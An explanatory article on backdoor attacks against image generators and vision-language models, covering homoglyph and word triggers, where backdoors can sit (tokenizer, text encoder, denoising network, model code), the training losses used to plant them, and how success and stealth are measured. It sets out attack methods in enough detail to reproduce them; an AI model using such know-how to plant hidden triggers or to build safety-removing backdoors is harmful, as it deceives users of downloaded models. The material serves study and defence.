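# Backdoor attacks on text-to-image and vision-language models

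## What a backdoor is, and how these models work

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a trained machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The model works as its users expect on all other inputs. The trigger may be a character, a word, a sentence pattern, a patch in an image or an object in a photograph. The target is the output that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, where the target is a wrong label; the usual reference is BadNets, a demonstration from 2017. Models that generate pictures or text give an attacker a much wider choice of targets. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in image generators, lists five kinds: a fixed image, a patch pasted onto the picture, an added object, a replaced object and an added style.

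Most people who use these models download them, whole or in parts, from public hubs such as Hugging Face, where a tampered copy looks just like a clean one. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) illustrated the danger with a tampered version of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. It produced the expected image when prompted for a boat on a lake, but produced an image of the singer Rick Astley when one letter "o" in the prompt was replaced with the Cyrillic "о".

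### From a prompt to a picture

One letter can do that because of how the system processes a prompt such as "a boat on a lake". A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary (tokens), gives each piece a number, and pads the list to a fixed length. It works on the characters' codes, not their shapes. The Latin "o" has the code U+006F and the Cyrillic one has U+043E, so two prompts that look identical on a screen become different lists of numbers. Such look-alike characters are called homoglyphs.

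The text encoder then turns the list of tokens into a list of vectors, the embedding of the prompt. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained so that matching images and captions get similar embeddings. Each vector depends on its own token and the tokens before it, so one odd character can also change the vectors for all the tokens that follow.

The picture starts as random noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, because that takes less computation. The denoising network estimates the noise in the current latent, removes some of it, and repeats this, typically over a few dozen steps. The prompt influences every step through cross-attention layers. The network computes a query vector for each region of the latent, and a key vector and a value vector for each token of the prompt. It compares a region's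 query with all the keys to get a set of weights, and the region receives the weighted average of the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the key vectors. For a region that is turning into a hull, the token "boat" will get most of the weight. After the last step, an image decoder converts the latent into pixels.

In the Rick Astley case, Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder. The denoising network and the decoder run normally, but on vectors that describe the wrong subject.

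Their experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Stable Diffusion 3.5 adds a second type of text encoder, T5, and replaces the older denoising network with a transformer in which text and image tokens attend to one another directly. Research has been slower to adopt the newer design. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026), which tests defences, ran its main experiments on versions 1.5 and XL and added 3.5 as a further check. All of these versions turn text into vectors that steer the denoising.

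### From a picture to an answer

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a question, and writes text. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design. Suppose a user submits a photograph and asks what is in the lake. An image encoder, often the image half of CLIP, converts the photograph into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. A connector, commonly one or more linear layers, maps these into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and writes the answer token by token.

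*CBV*, an attack study from May 2026, gives an example similar to the one with the boat. It uses a tampered version of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Given a clean photograph and the question about the lake, the model describes a girl wading in the water with an island behind her. Given the photograph with the trigger added, it describes a dog paddling in the same water with the same island behind it. The rest of the sentence is almost unchanged, so a reader who has not seen the picture has no reason to doubt the description.

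How developers adapt these models also matters to an attacker. According to Zhong and colleagues, fine-tuning for question answering usually adjusts the connector or the language model and keeps the image encoder fixed. A backdoor in the encoder would therefore survive that fine-tuning unchanged. Struppek and colleagues similarly observe that most applications use CLIP's text encoder without modifying it.

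### Two conditions

Write M for the clean model and M* for the tampered one, x for a clean input, and τ(x) for the same input with the trigger added. M* contains a backdoor if

- M*(x) ≈ M(x) for clean inputs, and
- M*(τ(x)) ≈ the target.

Lin and colleagues use "specificity" for an attack's success on triggered inputs and "utility" for the model's normal behaviour on clean ones. They write the attacker's problem as minimising α·L(text) + β·L(noise) + γ·L(utility). The text and noise terms measure how far pictures are from the target when the trigger is in the prompt or in the starting noise, respectively. The utility term measures how far pictures from clean inputs drift from those of the clean model. Most attacks in the literature fit this formula with one weight or another set to zero. The attacker has to balance the terms, because one who pursues only the target will damage the clean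 behaviour and get caught.

The "≈" on clean inputs allows for small differences, which an attacker who retrains weights nearly always leaves. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that avoids them. It is placed in the code that defines the model's layers and adds s·T(x) to an internal vector, where s is a fixed direction that pushes the output towards the target, and T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. On clean inputs the addition is exactly zero, so no benchmark of clean inputs, however large, could reveal the backdoor. "The model" therefore has to include its code as well as its learned weights.

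There is a practical test in the definition: run the triggered input through the clean model. With an honest copy of Stable Diffusion, the prompt with the Cyrillic "о" should not produce Rick Astley. The trigger has that effect only because somebody tampered with the model. (The test needs a clean copy, of course, which a user may not have if the attacker trained the model from scratch.)

### What a backdoor is not

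Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as modified test inputs that make a deployed model misbehave. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) write such an input as X + δ, with δ kept small enough that people do not notice the change. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for a δ that fools it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger first and then changes the model to respond to it.

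A jailbreak also leaves the model unchanged. It is a prompt that lets a user get around restrictions on the output, such as a roundabout description of a scene that the generator would refuse to draw if asked directly. Prompt injection, as NIST defines it, exploits the mixing of untrusted input with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the designer of an application. An attacker could write an instruction into the photograph of the lake and hope that the vision-language model follows it. Either attack can work against a model that nobody has tampered with. The categories overlap when a backdoor's target is the removal of safety behaviour, because the trigger then works as a jailbreak built in beforehand.

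Backdoors are even easier to confuse with data poisoning, because poisoned data is a common way to plant them. NIST classifies backdoors as poisoning attacks, and *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 papers, merges the two categories where both occur, citing their similarity. But neither category contains the other. Attackers can plant a backdoor without poisoned data by editing a model's weights or code, and poisoning can work without a trigger. Nightshade, for example, corrupts what a model draws for an ordinary word. The difference matters when testing a model, because a change that needs no trigger is visible in ordinary use.

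Image generators can also have biases that nobody planted. Struppek and colleagues started from an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character can push a clean generator towards biased pictures, presumably because such characters accompany particular places and people in the training captions. An odd result from a Cyrillic letter is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if a clean model responds differently.

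### Cases at the edge

Many triggers in current research are ordinary language. The September 2026 tests in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* include an invisible character and the Cyrillic "о", but also "beautiful cat", "cool car" and the sentence "I like this photo." *BlackMirror* (2026), a study of detection, uses "kitty" and "latte". NIST's glossary requires that the trigger of a trojan (its near-synonym for a backdoor) be rare in normal use, because users would otherwise grow suspicious. This seems like good advice for an attacker but too strict a definition. A model that draws the wrong thing whenever someone types "latte" still meets both conditions, although it is easier to catch and its victims set it off themselves.

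Zhong and colleagues trigger their backdoor with a mismatch between the question and the image, such as a question about a red curtain when the curtain is white. The word "red" does not activate it if the object really is red. They point out that a colour-blind user, or a child who calls every tablet an iPad, could activate the backdoor by accident, with no attacker present.

As a trigger becomes more common, fewer inputs are clean, until none are. The Silent Branding attack, which makes a logo appear in pictures whatever the prompt, is at that end of the scale. Such an attack may be malicious and hard to notice, but it has no trigger, so it is poisoning or planted bias and not a backdoor.

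Neither condition depends on intent, so an edit made for safety can meet both. Struppek and colleagues used their technique to make an encoder treat words associated with nudity as if they were absent, so that the generator would not draw nudity. The words act as triggers, the empty text is the target, and other prompts work as before, so the edit is a backdoor by mechanism. It lacks concealment when the developer announces it as a safety feature, but the word "hidden" applies again if nobody tells the users.

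AnyDoor is harder to place. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, touch neither the training data nor the weights. They compute a single pattern of pixel changes, A, meant to work on any image V, and choose a trigger T for the question Q, by default the word "SUDO". They want

- M(A(V), Q) = M(V, Q), and
- M(A(V), T(Q)) = the harmful answer.

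This attack meets the same two conditions for a backdoor, but the attacker tampers with the image instead of the model. Lu and colleagues imagine someone sticking the pattern on a robot's camera so that it covers everything the robot sees. The robot then answers users normally until a malicious user includes the trigger word. The attacker uses the image to set up the attack because pixels leave much more room for manipulation than a short question does, and uses text to activate it because a person can supply text at any moment.

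They tested this on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. When everyday photographs had a patterned frame, the model answered 89.5% of triggered questions with the exact target sentence. The test set had only 200 samples, so the margin of error is about four points either way. Small patches in the corners of the same photographs worked 3% of the time in one version of the attack, and larger ones worked 87.5% of the time. The model's behaviour without the trigger also changed considerably, with answers to clean questions scoring about 73 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with reference answers. The trigger was imprecise too, since a lowercase "sudo" produced the target sentence 59.5% of the time. On synthetic images, random noise cut the success rate from 95.5% to 45.5%, while cropping and resizing made no difference.

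By the swap test, AnyDoor is an adversarial example with a separate trigger. The attack still works when a clean copy of the model is put behind the same camera, and it stops when the pattern is peeled off. The name "backdoor" does fit the camera, pattern and model taken as one system, and a buyer of that system might reasonably not care about the distinction. A defender should care, because a scan of the weights would find nothing.

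### What the attacker controls

Different attackers can reach different parts of the system, and a result that assumes one kind of access may tell little about another.

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights of a model or of one component | The victim's other components and prompts | Struppek and colleagues: a tampered text encoder on a look-alike download page |
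| Supplier of model code | The program that defines the layers | Later fine-tuning, user data, prompts | Briglia and colleagues |
| Data supplier | Part of the training set | The choice of model and the training procedure | Zhong and colleagues |
| Adapter author | A small file of added weights, such as a LoRA | The base model that the user already has | The "cool car" trigger, from an attack named MasqLoRA |
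| Prompt or image author | The input at the time of use | Data, weights and code | Lu and colleagues |

Someone who controls only the input can set off a backdoor but cannot plant one. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test data. This description fits when the trigger is an invisible character, which somebody has to insert into the prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool for improving prompts could do this. The description fits much less well when the trigger is a word like "latte", which users may type anyway, or a mismatch that they produce by mistake.

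Briglia and colleagues argue that controlling the training of a modern vision-language model is often impractical because it requires enormous resources. This is a fair objection to attacks that involve training from scratch, but it applies less to an attacker who downloads a finished component and alters it. Struppek and colleagues inserted a single backdoor this way in under two minutes.

### Measuring success, stealth and utility

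The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the target appears in the output. For a classifier, this is a simple count. Struppek and colleagues doubted that it suited image generators, because whether a picture matches a description is partly subjective, and they used similarity scores instead. Later work mostly uses another model to judge the output. Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o and, separately, an image classifier, while *BlackMirror* uses a vision-language model. These models misclassify some images, so small differences between the rates in different papers mean little.

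Successful attacks are easier to count when the output is text, but the result still depends on what counts as a success. Lu and colleagues report both exact matches and answers that merely contain the target sentence. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds the share of clean inputs that produce the target. This figure deserves more attention than it gets, because a model that outputs "boat" for every picture of a dog, with or without a trigger, would have a perfect success rate without having a backdoor.

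A CLIP score measures how closely an image matches a text, instead of counting yes-or-no results. It is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings A and B, A·B/(‖A‖‖B‖). Comparing images generated with the trigger to a description of the target measures how well the attack works. The model's utility is measured by comparing images generated without the trigger to their prompts.

An attacker who wants to replace one object also needs the image to keep everything else in the prompt. Lin and colleagues measure this with a preservation rate. Suppose the attack turns a boat into a swan, and the prompt is "a boat on a lake at sunset". The judge ignores the boat and checks whether the image shows a lake and whether it shows a sunset. If only one of the two is present, the rate is 0.5. The Rick Astley backdoor would score close to zero, but its purpose is to discard the prompt, so the low score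 doesn't mean the attack failed.

Utility on clean prompts usually comes as an FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A separate network converts two large sets of images, one real and one generated, into vectors, and the formula compares their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means the images are more alike. The clean Stable Diffusion scored 17.05 in tests by Struppek and colleagues. The FID improved when they planted more backdoors of the Rick Astley type in one encoder, up to 32, so a good FID is not evidence that a model is clean. LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, is closer to the definition because the tester gives the clean and backdoored models the same prompt and starting noise, then compares their results directly. For vision-language models, researchers compare clean answers with human-written ones, usually using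 BLEU and CIDEr scores, or run a general test such as MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about images.

Stealth is harder to measure with one number because it depends on who is looking and what tools they use. For automatic detectors, the common measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random triggered input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC can also measure how well a method finds the trigger within a prompt, by comparing trigger tokens with the other tokens instead of comparing whole inputs.

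Neither AUROC nor plain accuracy reflects how rare triggers would be in actual use. The September 2026 tests, for instance, use 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. If one prompt in 10,000 carried a trigger, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean prompts would raise about 100 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

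## Where in an image generator a backdoor can sit

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion consists of parts that different groups trained separately, and each part works on whatever the previous one passes to it. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *BAGM*, write such a system as

M = G(L(x), y)

Here x is the tokenized prompt, L is the text encoder, G is the denoising network, and y is the latent, which begins as random noise. An attacker can interfere with any of these four. Vice and colleagues attacked the first three with the same goal each time: to make ordinary words such as "burger" produce pictures of branded products. The models they attacked are now old, but few other studies test a single goal on several parts of the system.

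### What each place allows

The tokenizer is the simplest place to tamper with. The attacker adds a rule that finds the trigger word's number in the list and either replaces it with the target's number or inserts the target's number beside it. A user types "burger", and the text encoder receives the equivalent of "McDonald's burger". Vice and colleagues call this a "surface" attack. It changes no weights, so it can produce only pictures that a user could have got by typing a different prompt. The rule is also in readable code, and Vice and colleagues concede that someone who knows the field could find it easily, though less easily if the code sits deep inside a software kit or behind an online service.

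Their "shallow" attack alters the weights of the text encoder. The encoder receives the correct list of numbers but turns it into vectors that describe a branded burger. This gives the attacker more freedom than swapping words, because the vectors can take values that no prompt would produce. But an unaltered denoising network still draws the picture, so the attacker is mostly limited to things that network can already draw. The Rick Astley backdoor is of this type. A popular encoder is an attractive target because several generators may use it. Two of the three systems that Vice and colleagues attacked had the same CLIP encoder.

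Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 combine the output of several text encoders, so an attacker who tampers with one controls only part of the description. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) examines how attack success varies across these encoders, and criticises earlier work for relying on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only one.

In the "deep" attack, the tokenizer's numbers and the text encoder's vectors are correct, but the denoising network responds to them wrongly. An attacker who can retrain this network can teach it to produce images it couldn't before, such as an unknown company's logo or an exact arrangement of pixels. A clean text encoder doesn't protect against this attack, because the backdoor is in the denoising network.

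The starting noise can hold the trigger, but the backdoor itself is still in the weights of the denoising network, which the attacker has trained to produce the target when the noise contains a certain pattern. This type of attack came first. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that early diffusion models had a denoising network but no text encoder, so there was no prompt to put a trigger in. BadDiffusion, the attack in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models* (2023), dates from this stage.

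In a text-to-image system, the user types the prompt but the software samples the noise. An attacker who wants to use a noise trigger therefore needs some control over the running software as well as the weights. Someone who has only uploaded a model to a public hub is unlikely to have that control. The advantage of a noise trigger is that inspecting the prompt can't reveal it.

*TooBad* (2026) notes that stamping an arbitrary pattern, such as a stop sign, into the noise makes it non-Gaussian, meaning its values no longer follow the bell curve the software normally draws them from. *TooBad* instead searches for a pattern that already pushes the clean model towards the target, so the model needs less retraining. The paper reports that this cuts the time needed to plant the backdoor by an order of magnitude.

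Vice and colleagues did not attack the image decoder. An attacker could conceivably tamper with it, but the decoder never receives the prompt, so a word could not trigger the backdoor directly. The trigger would have to be something in the latent.

The division into parts also helps defenders. A tester with clean copies of the parts can replace one at a time and see when the unwanted pictures stop.

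### One target, three places

Vice and colleagues imagine a fast-food company that pays a technology firm to build its brand into a new image generator. When a prompt contains "burger", the company's branding should probably appear, but subtly enough that nobody complains. In this scenario, the provider is the attacker and the users are the victims.

The Marketable Foods dataset was built to plant the shallow and deep backdoors. It began as about 3,000 stock images from the web. Removing those with no logo, a competitor's logo or the wrong subject (a restaurant building with a small sign, for example) left 1,376 images: 257 of McDonald's burgers, 618 of Coca-Cola drinks and 501 of Starbucks coffee. The triggers were "burger", "drink" and "coffee".

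The attacks targeted Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, three openly available generators with different designs. The experiments produced about 21,000 pictures using prompts from COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, so the trigger words appeared in ordinary descriptions of scenes.

Two models judged the results. A clean copy of CLIP sorted each picture into one of three classes: the ordinary product, the brand, or anything else. The share in the brand class is the first attack success rate. BLIP, a captioning model, also described each picture, and the share of captions that mention the target is the second. What Vice and colleagues call "robustness" is the share of pictures that CLIP put in either the product class or the brand class. For utility, they took prompts without a trigger and compared how confidently CLIP matched the pictures to those prompts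 before and after the attack. (They also report CLIP's average confidence in the brand, which follows the first success rate closely.)

| Generator | Place | Brand, by classifier | Brand, by caption | Product or brand | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Tokenizer | 47% | 12% | 87% | 0 |
| | Text encoder | 88% | 39% | 95% | 0.020 |
| | Denoising network | 76% | 25% | 92% | 0.007 |
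| Kandinsky | Tokenizer | 70% | 20% | 94% | 0 |
| | Text encoder | 69% | 25% | 98% | 0.007 |
| | Denoising network | 60% | 29% | 97% | 0.007 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Tokenizer | 88% | 34% | 99% | 0 |
| | Text encoder | 71% | 17% | 97% | 0.041 |
| | Denoising network | 67% | 8% | 98% | 0.008 |

The first success rate needs a baseline, because clean models draw branded food as well. Working backwards from the increases that Vice and colleagues report, the classifier found the brand in about 14% of pictures from the clean Stable Diffusion, 17% from Kandinsky and 22% from DeepFloyd-IF. Their abstract claims that the backdoors increase the bias towards the brands "by more than five times the usual". This is true of the shallow and deep attacks on Stable Diffusion. On the other two generators the factor is between 3.0 and 4.2. (For the tokenizer attack on Stable Diffusion they give 2.30, but 47% is about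 3.3 times the baseline, so they may have reported the increase there instead of the ratio.)

The classifier and the captions give very different results. BLIP probably misses many logos, since "a cup of coffee" is a good caption for a Starbucks cup. The classifier probably overcounts the brand, because it has only three classes and may put a burger in red and yellow packaging in the brand class. The share of pictures in which people would notice the brand is probably between the two, but Vice and colleagues did not ask people.

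This matters for comparing the places, because the two measures rank them differently. On Kandinsky, the attack on the denoising network has the lowest success rate when measured by classifier and the highest when measured by caption. The attacks also differed greatly in how much training they used. The results therefore show that a backdoor can work in any of the three places, but they are poor evidence that one place works best.

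The tokenizer results are easier to interpret because that attack adds no knowledge to the system, so its success depends on how well the clean model already draws the brand. Vice and colleagues conclude from the 88% on DeepFloyd-IF that the model's original training data contained pictures labelled with these brands. If a company were absent from the training data, an attacker promoting it would presumably achieve almost nothing by altering the tokenizer and would have to change weights.

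The robustness figures are less reassuring than they look. A picture counts if it shows either the product or the brand, so a Starbucks sign with no coffee would count. By the same backward calculation, the clean models scored about 75%, 75% and 83%, so every attack raised the figure, possibly because the attacks made the food more prominent in the picture. If so, other things in the prompt, such as the people at the table, may have lost space, and this measure would not show that. The preservation rate that later work uses would be a better test.

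Utility barely changed. For the tokenizer the change is zero by construction, since the rule does nothing when the trigger is absent.

### What the attacker minimises

Lin and colleagues describe attacks in general with a single objective, α·L(text) + β·L(noise) + γ·L(utility). In the burger example, the text term is small if the word reliably produces a branded burger, whatever noise the software draws. The noise term is small if the attacker's pattern in the noise reliably produces one, and the utility term is small if all other prompts produce the same pictures as before.

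An attack that uses only words has β = 0, and one that uses only noise has α = 0. VillanDiffusion can use either kind of trigger, and *BadBlocks* (2025) describes it as an attack framework that unifies the two.

How an attacker measures "far from the target" depends on the place. For a text encoder, it can be the distance between two embeddings, so the attacker need not generate a single picture during training. A denoising network learns by estimating the noise that its trainers have added to a picture, and its usual loss is the average of

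‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε is the true noise, x_t is the noisy picture at step t, and ε_θ is the network's estimate. An attacker can keep this loss and change what the network trains on, so that prompts with the trigger come with pictures of the target.

The tokenizer attack doesn't fit the formula well because it involves no training. The shallow and deep attacks fit it with β = 0, but they also seem to lack a separate utility term. Vice and colleagues trained on the branded pictures, measured utility afterwards, and let the attacker decide how far to go.

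Tampering too heavily with a generator can turn a backdoor into a planted bias, which needs no trigger. In a follow-up, *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) used the same brands to make two tampered versions of each generator. One favours the brand when the prompt contains the trigger. The other, which they call "extreme", may show the brand even when the prompt does not contain the trigger.

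### Five kinds of target

The five kinds of target that Lin and colleagues list are easiest to compare on a single prompt. Suppose that it is "a dog on a beach" and that it also contains a trigger:

- With a fixed image, the model ignores the prompt and produces one particular picture, such as the same photograph of a hat every time.
- With an added patch, it draws the dog on the beach and pastes a small square with a logo into the corner.
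- With a replaced object, it draws a cat on the beach.
- With an added object, it draws the dog and puts a zebra next to it.
- With an added style, it draws the dog and the beach as a black-and-white photograph.

The attacker's target limits where the backdoor can sit. A word or an embedding can describe a cat, a zebra or a black-and-white photograph, so an attacker can produce the last three kinds of target through the tokenizer or the text encoder. A fixed image or a patch requires exact pixels. The denoising network is the natural place for those, because the same embedding gives a different picture for each draw of noise. BadT2I, an early attack on that network, can add a patch, replace an object or change the style. The branded burger is between an added patch and an added object, since the logo is meant to blend into the product.

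Unlike adding an object, replacing one conflicts with the prompt. The model must draw a cat for the word "dog" when the trigger is present but still draw a dog when it is absent, so the text term and the utility term pull its response to that word in opposite directions. The rest of the prompt may make the replacement harder. In "a dog on a leash", the vector for "leash" also carries information about the dog, so changing the word "dog" alone may not be enough. If the target is instead a zebra beside the dog, the model can satisfy both the prompt and the attacker. Lin and colleagues remark that targets that do not conflict with the prompt are easier to achieve.

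An experiment by Vice and colleagues does not contradict this, because its prompts gave the text encoder no competing meaning to overcome. They trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion to connect meaningless codes with the brands, then replaced "cat" with the code for McDonald's in prompts about cats, and did the same with trees and bikes for the other two brands. The classifier found the intended brand in 87% of 1,600 pictures, about the same as the 88% for related words such as "burger". A fair test of conflict would have kept the original words in the prompts along with the codes.

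Conflict with the prompt also affects how researchers should count successes. A picture with both a cat and a dog is a success if the attacker wanted to add a cat, but at best a partial success if the cat was supposed to replace the dog. Baselines differ too. A clean model will hardly ever draw a cat when asked for a dog, so nearly all the cats result from the attack, whereas some of the Starbucks cups would have appeared anyway. Users who ask for a dog and get a cat also know something went wrong, but a logo on a coffee cup looks like something the model learned from ordinary photographs.

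## Backdoors in the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues say their attack was the first to plant a backdoor in a text-to-image system by altering its text encoder. Carlini and Terzis had already put backdoors into CLIP's image encoder, but they had to train CLIP from scratch on poisoned data, which takes hundreds of GPU hours. Struppek and colleagues start from a trained encoder and need only a collection of English sentences. The attacker doesn't need images, OpenAI's training data for CLIP, or any knowledge of the generator the victim will use with the encoder.

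### How the encoder learns the trigger

The attacker makes two copies of the clean encoder. One copy, the teacher E, never changes. The other, the student Ẽ, becomes the tampered encoder. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce two losses. The first plants the backdoor:

L(backdoor) = average over prompts v of d(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

Here v ⊕ t is an ordinary prompt with the trigger t inserted, y is the target text, and d measures how far apart two embeddings are. The loss is low when the student gives triggered prompts the embedding that the teacher gives the target text. The second loss keeps clean prompts where they were:

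L(utility) = average over prompts w of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

The utility loss is low when the two copies of the encoder produce similar embeddings for a clean prompt w. The attacker minimises L(utility) + λ·L(backdoor), where λ sets the weight of the backdoor loss. Struppek and colleagues use negative cosine similarity as the distance d, so the minimum of each loss is −1.

A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the losses interact. Suppose the teacher gives "a boat on a lake" the vector (1, 0) and the target text about Rick Astley the vector (0, 1). Before any tampering, the boat prompt with a Cyrillic "о" gets (9, 2), which still points mostly towards the boat. Its cosine similarity to the target is 2/√85, or about 0.22. With λ = 1, three possible students compare as follows:

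| Student | Clean prompt | Triggered prompt | Utility loss | Backdoor loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | (1, 0) | (9, 2) | −1.00 | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| Well-planted backdoor | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | −0.98 | −0.89 | −1.87 |
| Every prompt becomes Rick Astley | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The third student has a perfect backdoor loss, but its summed loss is worse than the untouched encoder's, so training moves towards the second student.

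The similarities in the first two rows match the averages that Struppek and colleagues measured on the real encoder. Triggered prompts had a similarity of 0.22 to the target before the attack and 0.89 after it, while clean prompts kept a similarity of 0.98 to their original embeddings. When they left out the utility loss, the results were similar to the third row. Triggered prompts reached 0.99, clean prompts fell to 0.27, and the FID rose from about 17 to 155.

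### Replacing the prompt or adding to it

In a target-prompt attack, y is a single fixed text, so a triggered prompt produces an image of Rick Astley whatever else the user typed. This is why the preservation rate is low.

In a target-attribute attack, y is the user's own prompt with the attribute replacing the word that contains the trigger. Suppose the attribute is "black and white photo" and the trigger is a Cyrillic "а". If the prompt is "a dog on a beach, art" and the "a" in "art" is Cyrillic, the teacher receives "a dog on a beach, black and white photo". The student learns to match the teacher's embedding, so the generator draws the same scene without colour. Struppek and colleagues tried attributes including painting styles, hats, cigarettes and dragon tattoos.

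The trigger can also be an emoji or an ordinary word. In one demonstration, the word "male" added an extra attribute to pictures of men and left other pictures unchanged. In another, the names of politicians produced pictures of other people.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

When a trigger activates the backdoor, the picture matches the target text about as well as if the user had prompted with that text. Struppek and colleagues measured this with CLIP scores, multiplied by 100. Pictures from triggered prompts scored 30.8 against the target text, while pictures the clean generator made from the target text scored 30.3. An encoder trained without the backdoor loss scored 15.7, roughly the score for a picture unrelated to the text. The choice of homoglyph made almost no difference, since Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes of "o" worked as well as the Cyrillic one.

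For clean prompts, the FID rose only from 17.05 to 17.54. A second test paired the tampered text encoder with CLIP's own image encoder to classify photographs by picking the class name whose embedding was closest to the photograph's. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 69.2%.

They then planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character. As the number of target-prompt backdoors grew, the embeddings of triggered prompts matched their targets less closely, but the images still showed the intended subjects. Attribute backdoors barely affected one another.

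A target-prompt backdoor may leave part of the original scene in the image, particularly when the trigger is in an extra keyword added to the description, and the attacker may have to replace more than one character to remove that part. This is probably because a trigger near the end of a prompt can't change CLIP's vectors for the words before it. Attribute backdoors sometimes fail on subjects with a very fixed appearance, such as the actor Steve Carell. Struppek and colleagues show example images of these failures but don't say how common they are.

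The backdoor also works outside image generation. CLIP Retrieval is a search tool that finds pictures whose embeddings are close to the embedding of a query. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into the tool, without adapting it, and searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for "A boat on a lake, oil painting". They repeated the search 32 times, each time replacing an "o" with a different trigger, and the best matches were close to the hidden target texts instead of the query. The backdoors still work because the search tool uses the same text embeddings as the image generator, so a trigger that changes the embedding also changes which pictures the tool finds.

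### Removing concepts with a backdoor

The edit that makes an encoder ignore words connected to nudity is a target-attribute attack with an empty text as the attribute. Struppek and colleagues suggest doing the same for violence, propaganda or people's names. The edit is quick and doesn't change the much larger denoising network.

The protection covers only the chosen words. A prompt about taking a shower could still produce nudity, because the generator can still draw it and "shower" is still associated with it. A developer would have to think of every phrase that implies the concept, since a user could get around the edit with any phrase the developer missed. The evidence consists of sample pictures, with no count of how often the removal works.

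### Generators with several encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has one text encoder, but Stable Diffusion 3 has three: two from the CLIP family, with about 123 million and 695 million weights, and T5-XXL, with nearly 4.8 billion.

*Tuning Just Enough* applies the method of Struppek and colleagues to each encoder separately, and then tests all seven combinations in which at least one encoder is tampered with. The trigger is again a Cyrillic "о". The encoders an attacker must alter depend on the target:

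| Target | Smallest sufficient set | Success with that set | Success with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different scene | All three encoders | 98% | 98% |
| "Dog" becomes a cat, bird, cup, banana or sunglasses | The larger CLIP encoder | 100% | 100% |
| An added style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% | 100% |
| "Pointing" becomes holding, touching or kissing | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 76% |

Tampering with both CLIP encoders replaced the whole scene in 70% of cases. In the other 30%, the clean T5-XXL presumably preserved enough of the original prompt to interfere with the target. An attacker who supplies only one component would therefore struggle to replace a whole scene, as in the Rick Astley type of backdoor, but could still swap an object.

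The 76% for actions may understate how well the backdoor works. BLIP, the question-answering model that judged these pictures, could be wrong about who is touching whom. The altered encoders may also be passing on the right description to an image generator that often draws the action badly. This would fit the CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches the target text. They were 23.2 both for triggered prompts and for the clean model, which was apparently prompted for the action directly.

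A second version of the attack takes little compute even when the encoders are large. The attacker leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter for each of the three encoders. Together, the adapters have fewer than 0.2% as many weights as the encoders. Success rates were 99% for scenes and objects, 100% for styles and 77% for actions.

The FID of clean pictures changed little, from 24.5 for the untouched model to between 24.3 and 26.0 for the tampered ones. The study's other measure of utility, the CLIP score between pictures and their own clean prompts, is harder to accept because it is about 15 even for the untouched model. Struppek and colleagues got a similar score, 15.7, for pictures and unrelated texts, so either the scale is different or something went wrong in matching pictures to prompts.

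The method also worked on Stable Diffusion XL, which has two CLIP encoders. In tests with one target of each kind, its success rate was 90% for the scene, 98% for the object and 100% for the style. EvilEdit, an attack that edits the denoising network, reached only 46% for objects on this model, compared with 100% on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

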